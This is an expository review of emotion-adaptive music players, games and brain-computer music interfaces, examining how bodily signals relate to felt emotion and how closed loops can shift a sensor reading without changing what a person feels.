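# When emotion-adaptive systems optimise the signal instead of the feeling

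## Emotion, bodily signals and feedback loops

An emotion-adaptive system estimates a person's emotional state and changes what it shows, plays or says in response. It may base the estimate on the person's sweat, heartbeat, voice or face, or on what they type and click. Researchers have built music players, video games, virtual-reality scenes and chatbots that do this, usually to make people calmer, happier or more absorbed. The work is part of affective computing, a field that took shape in the 1990s around Rosalind Picard and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab.

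One of the earliest examples is the music player described in *The Affective DJ* (Healey, Picard and Dabek, 1998). It uses a wearable computer with a sensor on the palm to measure the skin's electrical conductance. Conductance rises as a person sweats, and the player treats it as an index of tension or excitement. At the end of each song, the player averages the last thirty seconds of the signal and subtracts the same average for the previous song. It stores the difference in a database as the song's effect on that listener. With enough entries, it can choose the next track to raise or lower conductance.

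The inventors tested the player on four people, who did homework or used a computer as they listened. The listeners first heard half an hour of random songs, to provide data. An "energizing" list was then meant to raise conductance by one microsiemens (a unit of conductance), and a "relaxing" list to lower it by the same amount. One recording failed because the sensor was in the wrong channel. For the other three listeners, the relaxing list always lowered conductance. The energizing list did not always raise it, possibly because the player had so few songs that it kept repeating the best-fitting one, which two people found annoying.

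Skin conductance fell, but it is hard to know whether anyone felt calmer. The listeners rated how much they liked each song and how relaxing or energising they found it. Conductance correlated with the second rating, but a person can judge a song to be relaxing without feeling calmer. The relaxing list also came last, after about an hour in the chair, so some of the fall may have had little to do with the music. If a listener's conductance dropped but she felt as tense as before, the player would have changed nothing she cares about, yet it would still record those songs as effective and play them again.

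Felt emotion is what a person experiences, and researchers usually measure it by asking them (self-report). Two dimensions describe most of it: valence, how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and arousal, how activated the person is. Anger and elation are both high in arousal but differ in valence. In *Music directs your mood*, a doctoral thesis on such music players, van der Zwaag (2012) distinguishes emotions, which last seconds to minutes and react to some event, from moods, which last minutes to hours and often have no obvious cause. Music players mostly aim at moods, but the difficulty of relating readings to feelings is the same for both.

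Elicitation means deliberately producing an emotion with a stimulus such as a film clip, a piece of music or a staged event. The resulting emotion tends to be weaker than its label suggests. In one experiment that van der Zwaag discusses, psychologists used music to put people in a "negative" mood. Their average valence fell by about 4 points from about 32 on a scale from 0 to 40, so they were still in a fairly good mood.

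A signal is the measured quantity, for example skin conductance. A recogniser is a model that estimates emotion from signals, and its estimate is the reading. Some recognisers are neural networks trained on labelled recordings. The one in the Affective DJ is little more than the assumption that lower conductance means lower arousal.

### What the sensors measure

Electrodermal activity depends on sweat, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. Electrodes on the palm or fingers apply a small fixed voltage, and the resulting current is used to calculate the skin's conductance, usually between 2 and 20 microsiemens. In *Physiological Signals and Their Use in Augmenting Emotion Recognition for Human–Machine Interaction*, Knapp, Kim and André (2010) divide the signal into a slowly drifting level and quick responses on top of it, such as the jump when something startles a person. They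 add that room temperature and physical activity mainly disturb the slow level. A thirty-second average like the Affective DJ's also mostly captures that level.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. Researchers commonly measure it with an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The sympathetic branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up, and the parasympathetic branch slows it down. Breathing strongly influences the fluctuations that repeat every two and a half to seven seconds or so, and people can change their breathing at will.

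Facial electromyography (EMG) measures the voltage on the skin when motor neurons fire and the muscle beneath contracts. Electrodes commonly sit over the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brow into a frown, and the zygomaticus major, which pulls the mouth into a smile. EMG can detect contractions too brief or faint for an observer to notice.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the very small electric field that the combined firing of millions of neurons produces at the scalp. Many features researchers study are more than a thousand times smaller than the voltages from heart or muscle, so eye movements and a tense jaw easily contaminate the recording. A common analysis splits the recording into frequency bands, such as the alpha band at 8 to 13 hertz, and compares their strength across the head.

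All four are measurements of sweat glands, heart, muscle or brain, and how well any of them tracks felt emotion is an empirical matter.

### Open and closed loops

In an open-loop study the experimenter fixes the stimuli in advance. For *Cross-modal Elicitation of Affective Experience*, Mühl and Heylen (2009) prepared 180 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral combinations of a picture and a sound. They presented each for six seconds while recording EEG, heart activity, breathing and the two facial muscles. Fourteen people each went through the whole set in a random order that did not depend on their bodily responses, and rated their own valence and arousal after every stimulus. The instructions asked for a "gut response", so that people would report what they felt rather than what they thought of the picture. The song ratings in the Affective DJ trial could not be used to tell the two apart.

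A closed loop is an arrangement in which the next output depends on the reading of the person's response to the last one. Bontchev (2016), in *Adaptation in Affective Video Games*, describes a version from control theory. Let r(t) be a player's electrodermal activity at time t and r₀ the level that the designer wants. The error is then

e(t) = r(t) − r₀

and the game adjusts its difficulty to shrink that error, much as a thermostat switches the heating on and off. Engineers call this negative feedback. A game can also run on positive feedback, which enlarges the gap and drives the player towards ever stronger excitement, at the price of unstable performance.

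Van der Zwaag ran both arrangements on the same eight office workers at Philips Research in the Netherlands. Over nine training sessions, a music player had recorded how each of 36 songs from a worker's own collection tended to shift skin conductance. In "up" and "down" sessions, it played eight songs from a preset list, those most likely to raise or lower conductance respectively. In "dynamic" sessions, the loop was closed, so the player compared conductance with the worker's baseline after each song and chose a "down" song if it was too high and an "up" song if it was not.

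The playlists set in advance did better than the closed loop. Conductance rose in every kind of session, probably because it tends to rise gradually during desk work, but it rose less with the "down" lists than with the "up" lists. The closed loop was meant to hold conductance near the baseline and failed. After the opening song it chose "down" songs about four times in five, yet conductance still rose much as it did in the "up" sessions. Van der Zwaag suspects that switching abruptly between very different songs was itself stressful. The journal version, *Directing Physiology and Mood through Music* (van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink, 2013), concludes that the player can direct both conductance and mood, though the support for this comes from the open-loop sessions.

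Closed loops also differ in whether they learn. The dynamic sessions followed a fixed switching rule, although the songs it switched between came from a learned model. The game in Bontchev's diagram can follow a fixed rule throughout, becoming easier when arousal is too high. A learning loop uses data to find which outputs change the reading. *Tune in to your emotions* (Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink, 2011) gives the most explicit account of how this works, for a music player that uses the temperature of the little finger.

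Their method takes the average temperature in the last minute of a song, standardises it against the rest of the session, and subtracts the corresponding value for the song before. A warm finger tends to cool and a cool one tends to warm whatever is playing, a regularity known as the law of initial values. So the model fits a straight line that predicts the change from the starting temperature, and keeps only what the line fails to explain:

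corrected change = (z₁ − z₀) − (w₁z₀ + w₀)

Here z₀ and z₁ are the standardised temperatures before the song and at its end, and w₁ and w₀ are the slope and intercept of one listener's line. Three men each heard 27 songs nine times. The nine corrected changes for a song give a probability curve, and the player selects the songs most likely to move temperature in the chosen direction.

This calculation does not include felt emotion. Janssen and colleagues left it out on purpose, because recognisers that infer emotion from the body had performed disappointingly, and set the player a "physiological goal state" instead. They checked mood only indirectly. Before the study, the men had rated songs from −2 to +2 for how they expected each to make them feel. The songs that the player selected to cool the finger averaged 0.8, against −0.4 for those it selected to warm it. That is encouraging, but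 the ratings were at least about a month old by then, and they measured expected feelings, not the men's mood at their desks while the songs played.

With a fixed rule, a designer decides what the system does at each reading, presumably for a reason related to emotion. A learning loop of this sort keeps whatever changed the reading, even if that is a song that cools the finger for a reason unrelated to mood.

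### From affective computing to generated content

Picard (1997) named the field in *Affective Computing* and defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Influencing emotion was therefore an aim from the start, alongside the better-known one of enabling computers to recognise and express it. Janssen and colleagues think Picard was probably also the first to describe a music player that responds to the listener's emotions. Artists had been turning bodily signals into sound well before that. In 1965 the composer Alvin Lucier performed a piece that converted the alpha waves in his EEG into sound, though Knapp and colleagues point out that he had no direct intention of quantifying emotion.

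Games took up the idea soon after Picard's book. In *Relax-to-Win*, an early example in Bontchev's review, players raced dragons whose speed depended on the player's skin conductance, used as a measure of relaxation. Designers began to use the term "affective loop" in different ways. In one early usage, people act out an emotion with their bodies, whether or not they feel it, and the system's response draws them further into it. In the usage that became common in game research, the system elicits an emotion, detects it and responds, without the player having to do anything deliberately.

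Early systems chose from a few options, such as the songs in a library, a game's difficulty settings or the lighting in a room. Game developers then turned to procedural content generation, in which algorithms produce levels, dialogue, quests or camera angles. Bontchev describes a growing number of attempts to do this during play, in response to a changing model of the player. *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) presents a prototype that generates music and adjusts it in response to the listener's brain signals. A music player with 27 songs is limited to the effects of those songs, whereas a generator can try far more outputs, some of which may change the signal without doing much for the listener.

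### When the reading moves

When a closed loop moves the reading where the designer wanted, the feeling may move with it. The "up" and "down" lists at Philips are a modest example, though with an open loop. Workers reported slightly more energy after the lists that raised their conductance than after the lists that held it down. Van der Zwaag concedes that the relevance of this difference is open to question, but argues that the bodily changes confirm an effect of the music even where listeners were not conscious of one. They do confirm an effect on the body, but the argument is weaker for mood because it treats the signal as evidence of the feeling.

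The reading may also have changed without a change in feeling. Skin conductance can fall because a room cools or a listener stops fidgeting, and heart-rate variability can shift because someone breathes more slowly. In each case, the person may feel much the same as before.

The remaining possibility is that the reading and the feeling move in opposite directions, so the system records a success while the person feels worse. A wrong assumption about the signal is enough to cause this. The music player that Janssen and colleagues built tries to cheer listeners up by cooling their fingers, because in a pilot study with 24 people, eight minutes of sad music left fingers warmer than happy music did. But Van der Zwaag found a weak tendency for warmer fingers to accompany more pleasant moods. If that holds for a particular listener, a player that succeeds in cooling her finger is choosing songs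 that make her gloomier.

The temperature trace could look identical in all these cases. Telling them apart requires an independent measure of the emotion, one that the system has no access to and gets no reward for improving. The Philips workers supplied one by filling in a mood questionnaire before and after each set of songs. Mühl and Heylen note that questionnaire answers can be biased or untruthful and that asking may disturb the state being measured, and they recommend combining several kinds of check.

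## How well bodily signals reveal emotion

To learn how well a signal tracks an emotion, researchers need to know when a person feels it, so they elicit the emotion themselves. They use films, music, photographs, relived memories, and staged events, such as a computer game secretly programmed to malfunction or a stressful task during which the experimenter harasses the participant. A clip that frightens one viewer may bore another, so researchers have to check that the intended emotion occurred.

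### Producing an emotion and checking it

Many laboratories use stimuli that hundreds of people have already rated. Mühl and Heylen took theirs from two such collections, the International Affective Picture System and its counterpart for sounds. On a nine-point scale of valence, the unpleasant pictures they chose averaged 2.27 and the pleasant ones 7.49, though individual ratings varied widely. The collections also contain almost nothing that is both very pleasant and calm, and their unpleasant items tend to be more arousing. The unpleasant sounds averaged 6.84 for arousal and the pleasant ones 5.51. A recogniser trained to separate pleasant from unpleasant on such material may therefore succeed partly by detecting arousal.

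Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) pooled 687 studies that tried to produce happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety in adults. Most procedures worked, and pictures worked best overall. The differences between emotions were moderate, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. Effects were larger on what people said they felt than on other outcomes. They were also larger in studies without a cover story, so some people may have reported the emotion they thought the experimenter wanted.

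An emotion can fade before the measurement ends. In *Toward an Emotional Individual Motor Signature* (2021), 26 people recalled joyful, sad or neutral memories and then improvised simple movements. After moving, they still felt the intended emotion, but less strongly than just after the recall. A single label such as "joy" for a whole recording therefore fits some parts of it better than others.

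All these checks come down to asking people how they feel. As an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, points out, a memory test has right and wrong answers, but only the person concerned knows how happy or scared they are. Observers can rate a face or voice, but someone wired to recording equipment may not show much. A difference in heart rate between two clips suggests the clips put people in different states, but using it to validate the emotion would be circular when the question is whether heart rate tracks emotion.

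It also matters when people are asked how they feel. *Neural and physiological data from participants listening to affective music* (Daly, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that collected these reports at different times. In one, 31 listeners heard twelve-second clips of film music and after each clip rated eight statements of the form "The music made me feel…". In others, listeners used an on-screen tool to report their feelings continuously as the music played. Continuous reports catch changes that a single rating would miss, but they require arm and eye movements, which can contaminate the recordings. The researchers added control conditions to a brain-scanning experiment to account for those movements.

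### From the emotion to the signal and back

Elicitation experiments start from an emotion and measure how often a signal accompanies it. A recogniser has to work backwards, from the signal to the emotion. Cacioppo and Tassinary (1990), in *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals*, warned psychologists against treating the two as interchangeable. The chance of a signal given an emotion can be high while the chance of the emotion given the signal is low. Bayes' theorem connects them:

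P(fear | response) = P(response | fear) × P(fear) ÷ P(response)

Suppose, for illustration, that a bodily response occurs in 80% of the moments when a person is afraid and 30% of the moments when they are not, and that they are afraid 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, the person is afraid in 50, and the response occurs in 40 of those. It also occurs in 285 of the other 950. The person is therefore afraid in only 40 of the 325 moments when the response occurs, or about 12%.

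The response still more than doubles the probability of fear, from 5% to 12%. But a system that treated every response as fear would be wrong about seven times in eight. In a laboratory where frightening clips fill half the session, the same response from the same body would indicate fear about 73% of the time. An accuracy figure from an experiment therefore depends partly on how often the experimenter made people afraid.

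### Do emotions have distinct bodily patterns?

If the response accompanied 3% of moments without fear instead of 30%, the probability that it indicated fear would rise from 12% to about 58%. Single signals rarely come close to being this specific. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020), skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal, whereas heart rate, facial muscles and the strength of the startle reflex follow valence. Anger, fear and excitement can all raise skin conductance. A combination of signals might identify emotions better if each emotion produces a distinct combination.

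Psychologists have argued for a century about how well bodily signals reveal emotion. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) describe a classical view, which holds that episodes of anger share a pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, sweat glands and other organs, and that fear has a different pattern. They compare such a pattern to a fingerprint, which varies with pressure and sweat but still identifies one person. The rival, constructionist view holds that the body prepares for whatever the situation demands. Shouting in anger places different demands on the heart than freezing in anger, so a shared pattern would be surprising. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the founders of this view, is a senior author of the Siegel paper. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation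 in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) describe a position in between, which holds that episodes vary but each emotion still has a typical pattern that identifies it.

Kreibig (2010) reviewed 134 studies and concluded that there was strong evidence for distinct bodily patterns in different emotions. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, which uses the pulse to detect anger, she found that in most studies of anger, heart rate, diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between beats) and blood vessel resistance rose, while heart-rate variability and parasympathetic activity fell. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig gave small studies the same weight as large ones and did not define numerically what counted as the typical response. Her review also put little emphasis on comparing emotions with each other. This matters because a rise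 in heart rate found in most studies of both anger and fear would not help tell the two apart.

Siegel and colleagues therefore ran a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies of adults without clinical conditions, from a search that covered 1950 to 2013. For each measure they calculated the change from a resting baseline in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean during the induction − mean at baseline) ÷ standard deviation

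The analysis covered 739 effects from anger, fear, happiness, sadness, disgust and neutral inductions. Across the emotions, 59.4% of the measures increased on average, so the inductions clearly affected the body, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied between studies. For 54% of the average effects, a moderate to substantial part of the variation came from real differences between results rather than chance. The method of induction, such as films or imagery, explained little of this variation. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings, made the effects smaller.

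However, the meta-analysis had much more data on some signals and emotions than on others. Heart rate accounted for 244 of the 739 effects and heart-rate variability for only 36, while data on the volume of air per breath came from only two studies. Anger accounted for 286 effects and disgust for 51. The researchers excluded facial muscles, reasoning that the two most often recorded follow valence and not specific emotions. The meta-analysis could therefore have missed a pattern that depends on a rarely measured signal.

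According to Robert Levenson, a leading defender of distinct patterns, the results may also be weak because looking at photographs in a laboratory doesn't arouse emotions strong enough to bring out their patterns, which could still appear in real life. He also thinks that detecting a complete pattern may require measuring the gut, which is very difficult. Kreibig suggests that some emotion words cover more than one state. Disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilation, for example, might each have a consistent pattern that disappears when researchers average the two.

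There is newer evidence on this side too. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) looked for recurring states in autonomic recordings, using a method that could detect a state at any time, whatever emotion the current clip was meant to produce. Even so, the states occurred more often during some clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may have contributed. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) links patterns of facial activity to specific emotions and argues that valence and arousal cannot account for them. It concedes that when people from different cultures label expressions in their own words, they agree only on valence and arousal. But those labelling studies concern what human observers can see, and a sensitive camera might detect more.

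Siegel and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that differences in method hide the patterns. Two research groups, Stephens and colleagues (2010) and Kragel and LaBar (2013), used the same music and films to produce emotions. Each found autonomic patterns that distinguished the emotions in its own experiment, but the two sets of patterns did not match. Successful classification also doesn't show that any angry person's body had the "anger" pattern, because a classifier can succeed if each episode of anger is closer to the average for anger than to the averages for other emotions. Siegel and colleagues compare the "anger" pattern to the average middle-class American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014 although no actual family did.

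On this evidence, it seems unlikely that each emotion has one bodily pattern that holds for all people and situations. Patterns could still work for one person or one kind of task, and many emotion-adaptive systems would need only that. The music player at Philips, for example, learned each worker's responses separately.

### Whether feeling, body and face move together

Even without a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion, a system could track the strength of a known emotion if feeling, physiology and expression rose and fell together. In *The Tie That Binds?*, Mauss and colleagues (2005) measured all three second by second while people watched a film that produced amusement and sadness. Facial behaviour tracked reported feeling closely, but physiology tracked it only modestly. Facial behaviour and physiology were more closely linked in people who felt more intense amusement, but not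 in people who felt more intense sadness.

The meta-analysis by Lench and colleagues also found that changes in experience, behaviour and physiology were correlated, which supports the classical view. But Siegel and colleagues point out that it combined all the physiological measures into one overall effect, so it cannot show whether emotions differ in their bodily patterns.

Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with constructionist theory in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, describe the proposal as using basic emotion theory to explain states that regulate the body and constructionist theory to explain feelings. They do not accept that their own constructionist theory is only about feelings. If the proposal were right, a recogniser could measure the bodily state accurately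 and still be a poor guide to what the person feels.

Expressions in daily life follow feelings less reliably than they did in front of Mauss's film. In Western studies, people scowl in only about 35% of angry episodes, according to *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of a 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. That figure is the chance that an angry person scowls. Estimating the chance that a scowling person is angry also requires knowing how often people scowl when they are concentrating or squinting at the sun. People also smile on purpose. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary installed office doors in Beijing that opened when someone grinned, which gave even unhappy employees a reason to smile.

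### What machine learning can settle

Scientists hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute about emotion categories, since a computer could search far more data than a psychologist. The paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* examines machine-learning studies from both sides and concludes that machine learning has not settled it. According to InternetUA's summary, the models reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had built into them.

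Azari and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*. Researchers begin with categories such as anger and fear, and select films or music that separate them as well as possible. They then use supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples, to find the same categories in the recordings. If the classifier succeeds, the recordings differ between the selected stimuli. But the researchers chose those stimuli because they were different, so the data exclude ambiguous or unusual cases of anger.

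Results also depend on the choice of analysis. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study that had matched brain patterns to group-averaged ratings of 34 emotion categories. The new analysis, which assumed much less about the structure of the data, did not reproduce the original matches and instead found large differences between individuals.

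This weakens the original claim but does not prove that the categories are absent. An analysis that makes few assumptions may pick up the largest differences in the data, such as those between people's brains, and miss a small difference between anger and fear. Barrett also co-wrote the Westlin paper, so it comes from one side of the argument. Researchers do not even agree on how many emotions there are. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, note that counts of emotion categories run from six to over twenty, and they attribute part of the disagreement to differences in method.

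Barrett and her colleagues propose testing rival theories on the same varied data, including voice, words and context. That seems sensible, and it would also help engineers, because designers build their assumptions into a recogniser when they choose the stimuli and labels.

### How to train a recogniser

In *Physiological-Based Emotion Detection and Recognition in a Video Game Context*, Yang, Rifqi and colleagues (2018) recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, body movement and the activity of two facial muscles while 58 people played the football game *FIFA 2016*. They attached the skin-conductance sensor to the arch of the foot because players' hands move too much.

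To provide labels for training the recogniser, players watched a recording of each match afterwards and marked events that had triggered an emotion, such as a goal or a foul. For each event, they picked an emotion from a list and scored its valence and arousal from −3 to 3. The researchers then cut the signals into windows of 10, 14, 20 or 30 seconds around those events and reduced each window to 173 features, which are summary numbers such as the average heart rate or the number of peaks in skin conductance. A learning algorithm had to use these features to tell emotional windows from an equal number taken at random from the rest of the match.

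For anger, the recogniser was right 70% of the time with ten-second windows and 59% with thirty-second ones, compared with about half the time for a guess. Longer windows probably dilute a brief reaction with whatever came before and after it. For unpleasant, low-arousal emotions, the recogniser did not reliably beat chance at any window length.

The equal numbers make this task easier than detecting anger in an adaptive game. Suppose the anger detector has the same error rate on angry windows as on others, detecting 70% of angry windows and giving false alarms on 30% of the rest. If a player is angry 5% of the time, only about 11% of the detector's alarms will be correct.

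Labels can also come from something other than the person's feelings. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025), in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, compare two early studies. Picard and colleagues (2001) identified which of eight emotions one person was trying to summon up, with 81% accuracy. Haag and colleagues (2004) reported 90% for valence and 97% for arousal, again with one person, who looked at emotional photographs. The higher figures may not show progress, because Haag's labels were other people's ratings of the photographs, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell within a range around those ratings. Neither study tested predictions against what the person said they felt. Mühl and Heylen cite work by Chanel and colleagues in which classification results differed significantly depending on whether the labels came from published norms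 or from participants' own ratings.

An emotion recogniser will apply whatever labels it is given, even where they make no sense. According to Northeastern Global News, emotion-recognition software in 2005 rated the *Mona Lisa* as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry.

### New people and new videos

Researchers estimate a recogniser's accuracy on test data that was not used to train it. Depending on how they split the data, the training and test sets may both contain windows from the same person. The recogniser can then learn that person's resting heart rate and usual ratings, which will not help it recognise a stranger's emotions.

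Coles and colleagues compared several splits in a competition that used a public dataset, the Continuously Annotated Signals of Emotion. To create the dataset, 30 volunteers in Germany watched eight videos of two to three minutes, two each for fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. They used a joystick to report valence and arousal continuously on nine-point scales. Sensors recorded heart activity, blood volume pulse, skin conductance, breathing, skin temperature and activity in three muscles.

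Twelve teams built models to predict the joystick reports from these signals. Every team beat random guessing in every test. Coles and colleagues also set a harder baseline, which ignored the signals and always predicted the average rating in the training data.

| What the test used | People seen in training? | Videos seen in training? | Teams that beat the average | Largest gain over the average |
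|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later parts of the same videos | Yes | Yes | 7 of 12 | 0.74 |
| New people | No | Yes | 7 of 12 | 0.50 |
| A new emotion | Yes | No | 5 of 12 | 0.71 |
| New videos for the same emotions | Yes | No | 3 of 12 | 0.52 |

The gains are reductions in prediction error, summed over valence and arousal. The same number of teams beat the average on new people as on familiar ones, but the largest gain was smaller on new people. Team 1 made smaller errors on new people than on later parts of the videos, while teams 4 and 8 made larger ones. Someone might therefore have concluded from team 1's results alone that bodily responses to emotion are much the same in everyone, and from team 8's alone that they differ from person to person.

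Teams had more difficulty with new videos than with new people. More teams passed the test on a new emotion, even though it also used unfamiliar videos. But its baseline was probably easier to beat, because the average rating of three emotions is likely to be a poor guess for the fourth.

To find out how much the signals contributed, Coles and colleagues took three promising models and replaced the test recordings with random numbers. Predictions got worse in all but one case, so the models did use the signals. But real signals improved predictions by at most 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. Even this may overstate their contribution, because a model that wasn't trained on pure noise may do worse with it than with no signal. The models had apparently learned much of their predictions from how people usually rate such videos.

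The competition's volunteers were few, mostly young and sitting still, and its teams had modest resources. The teams could also try their models on half of the test data up to three times, which would tend to inflate the results. Still, the competition is a more informative guide to current performance than a single accuracy figure, because all the teams worked with the same data and tests.

### Recognising the stimulus instead of the emotion

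A recogniser may do well on new people because it has learned to identify the video. For example, a loud noise one minute into a frightening clip might make everyone jump. If viewers rated the clip as high in arousal and low in valence, the recogniser can learn to associate a jump at that moment with those ratings. It will then predict a new viewer's rating quite well, even if that viewer jumped at the noise but was not afraid. With a different frightening clip that lacks the noise, the recogniser no longer has the cue it learned to use.

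This would explain why more teams succeeded with new people than with new videos. Another possible explanation is that the body really does respond differently to two frightening clips, as constructionists would expect. The competition's results fit both explanations. Either way, it is risky to rely on a model trained on eight videos to judge responses to a ninth.

The football experiment has a similar weakness. Players labelled goals, fouls and missed shots, and the non-emotional windows came from the rest of the match. A model could partly succeed by detecting that something had happened in the game, for example from the way a player moves after a goal. The label would usually be right, because goals usually please the scorer, but it would be wrong for a player who had stopped caring about the match.

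Mühl and Heylen guarded against this by checking that their pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures did not differ significantly in average brightness, nor their sounds in loudness, because both can affect brain recordings directly. They also left two seconds between the end of each stimulus and the questions, so that they could look for a brain response to the emotion after the stimulus had gone. These steps remove some obvious clues, but pictures and sounds differ in many other ways.

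Music is especially hard to control for. Daly and colleagues report that combining EEG with features of the music improved predictions of listeners' emotions. The music therefore carries information about how people will feel, and a model could pick up some of that information through EEG. In another of their experiments, changes in tempo produced matching changes in EEG rhythms. A recogniser that associates fast music with excitement could read the tempo from the EEG and report excitement even if the listener isn't excited. This shortcut is often harmless for ordinary prediction, because fast music does excite many people. But a system that can choose the tempo could raise the reported excitement without exciting the listener.

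### Stimuli chosen to move the reading

In all the tests described so far, the experimenter chose the stimuli independently of the recogniser's output, whereas a closed loop uses that output to choose them. Suppose a recogniser judges the effects of 35 out of 36 songs correctly but mistakes the effect of the other, whose rhythm makes people breathe slowly, for deep calm. In a fixed test, this is one error in 36, but a music player that looks for the calmest reading may choose that song every evening. The listener then mostly hears the song that the recogniser misjudges, even though the recogniser is no worse than before. How strongly selection favours such errors is a mathematical question, but high accuracy on the original 36 songs does not rule them out.

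The loop also changes how reliably the response indicates emotion. In the fear example, the person was afraid 5% of the time, and the response occurred in 80% of moments with fear and 30% of moments without it. When the response occurred, the person was therefore afraid 12% of the time. Suppose a horror game searches for effects that produce the response and finds flashes and bangs that work just as well on people who are not afraid. If the response then occurs in 80% of moments without fear too, the person is afraid in only 5% of the moments when it occurs. This is the same as the overall rate of fear, so the signal no longer provides any information about fear.

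Testing a recogniser on held-out videos shows whether it can cope with something new, but those videos are still ordinary, unlike much of what a generator might produce. Daly and colleagues built a brain-computer interface designed to change listeners' emotions with music it composed on the spot. In the final sessions, eight people continued to report their feelings as they listened to pieces that did not exist when the system was trained. Only reports of this kind can show whether the recogniser was still accurate for the music the loop had chosen.

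## Systems that adapt to a detected emotion

A system that adapts to emotion repeats five steps. It measures a signal, estimates an emotion from it, compares the estimate with a target, chooses an output, and measures the signal again to see the effect. *Affective Game Computing* (2023), a survey of games that respond to players' emotions, divides the same cycle into elicitation, sensing, detection and adaptation. Adaptation includes the comparison, because the game chooses its next stimuli to keep the player's experience within preset bounds.

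The brain-computer music system that Daly and colleagues tested on eight people completes the cycle in a minute. For the first twenty seconds, it plays music aimed at a particular state, such as high arousal. Over the next twenty, it estimates the listener's actual state. In the last twenty, it changes the music to shift that state, for instance by lowering arousal to calm the listener.

To do this, the system had to learn which changes to its music generator would move each listener from one state to another. Nineteen people took part in the calibration, ten in the training and eight in the final test. The system learned from three training sessions on separate days, each with 72 forty-second pieces meant to induce one state and then, halfway through, another. The final test consisted of 72 one-minute trials per person.

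*Affective brain–computer music interfacing* (2016) reports that the system distinguished three emotional states with up to 65% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing, and changed the eight listeners' states significantly more than chance would explain. The listeners reported their feelings during the music and rated their valence and arousal after each piece. They then counted high-pitched beeps for fifteen seconds, to reduce the influence of one piece on the next.

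Few similar systems come with such detailed reports of felt emotion. But the loop had only twenty seconds at a time to change anything, and each person had only one test session. An average success rate also cannot show whether the system's estimates and the listeners' reports diverged over the session. Daly and colleagues have published the bodily recordings and the reports, so other researchers could check this.

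### A loop that the listener steers

Ehrlich and colleagues' prototype turns a reading of the listener's emotion into music, and the listener tries to move that reading towards a target.

A session begins with about three minutes of calibration. The listener hears computer-generated sad, neutral and happy excerpts while a headset with 14 electrodes records EEG. A simple classifier then learns to separate the EEG from the happy excerpts from the EEG from the sad ones. After that, it converts the latest four seconds of EEG into a new score every half second:

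s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(w·f − b)))

Here f is a list of 70 numbers, the strength of five frequency bands at each electrode. The weights w and the threshold b come from the calibration, and α determines how sharply the score changes with the EEG. A score near 1 means the EEG resembles the listener's response to happy music, and a score near 0 means it resembles the response to sad music. The generator uses the score as its setting for both valence and arousal. As the score rises from 0 to 1, the music becomes twice as fast, with more notes, a higher pitch and a brighter harmony.

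The calibration labels describe the music, not the listener's feelings, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect the tempo from the EEG. In that case, a high score would produce fast music, which would help keep the score high.

In the first of two studies, Ehrlich and colleagues tested the music without the loop. Eleven people listened to 13 excerpts and rated their own emotional response to each. The median correlation between the generator's setting and a listener's ratings was 0.74 for arousal and 0.52 for valence. Ehrlich and colleagues concede that the listeners may have partly rated the emotion the music expressed instead of their own.

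In the second study, five men tried to control the music through their brain activity. In each trial, the system first averaged the score over fifteen seconds without music. If the average was below 0.5, the man had to push the music towards happy, and otherwise towards sad. He then had thirty seconds, with his eyes closed. The researchers asked each man to develop his own strategy and gave no hints. All five recalled emotional memories or thought of events they were looking forward to. One man reported that a "meditative state of mind" also worked for the sad task.

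Three of the five changed the score significantly in at least one task, by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). Some of this apparent control may have been the score returning to normal. The system called for happier music only when the resting score was low, and an unusually low score tends to rise on its own. The researchers then measured success as the change from that same resting score.

The best performer's results also suggest that controlling the score is different from controlling an emotion. In his first session, his classifier was right about only 47% of the calibration data, no better than chance, yet he controlled the music relatively well. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that he adapted to the classifier's shortcomings. If so, he learned how to change the score even though it was a poor measure of his response to happy and sad music.

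Ehrlich and colleagues reasoned that control over the music would imply control over one's own emotions, but they collected no ratings of felt emotion during the loop. The men filled in a mood questionnaire before each session and described their strategies afterwards. They may well have felt something, since they were recalling emotional memories, but the researchers acknowledge that tension in the face or neck could have contributed to the EEG changes. A listener may not need an emotion at all to control music in this way. Daly and colleagues built another interface in which 18 people tried to speed up music by imagining moving a hand and to slow it down by relaxing.

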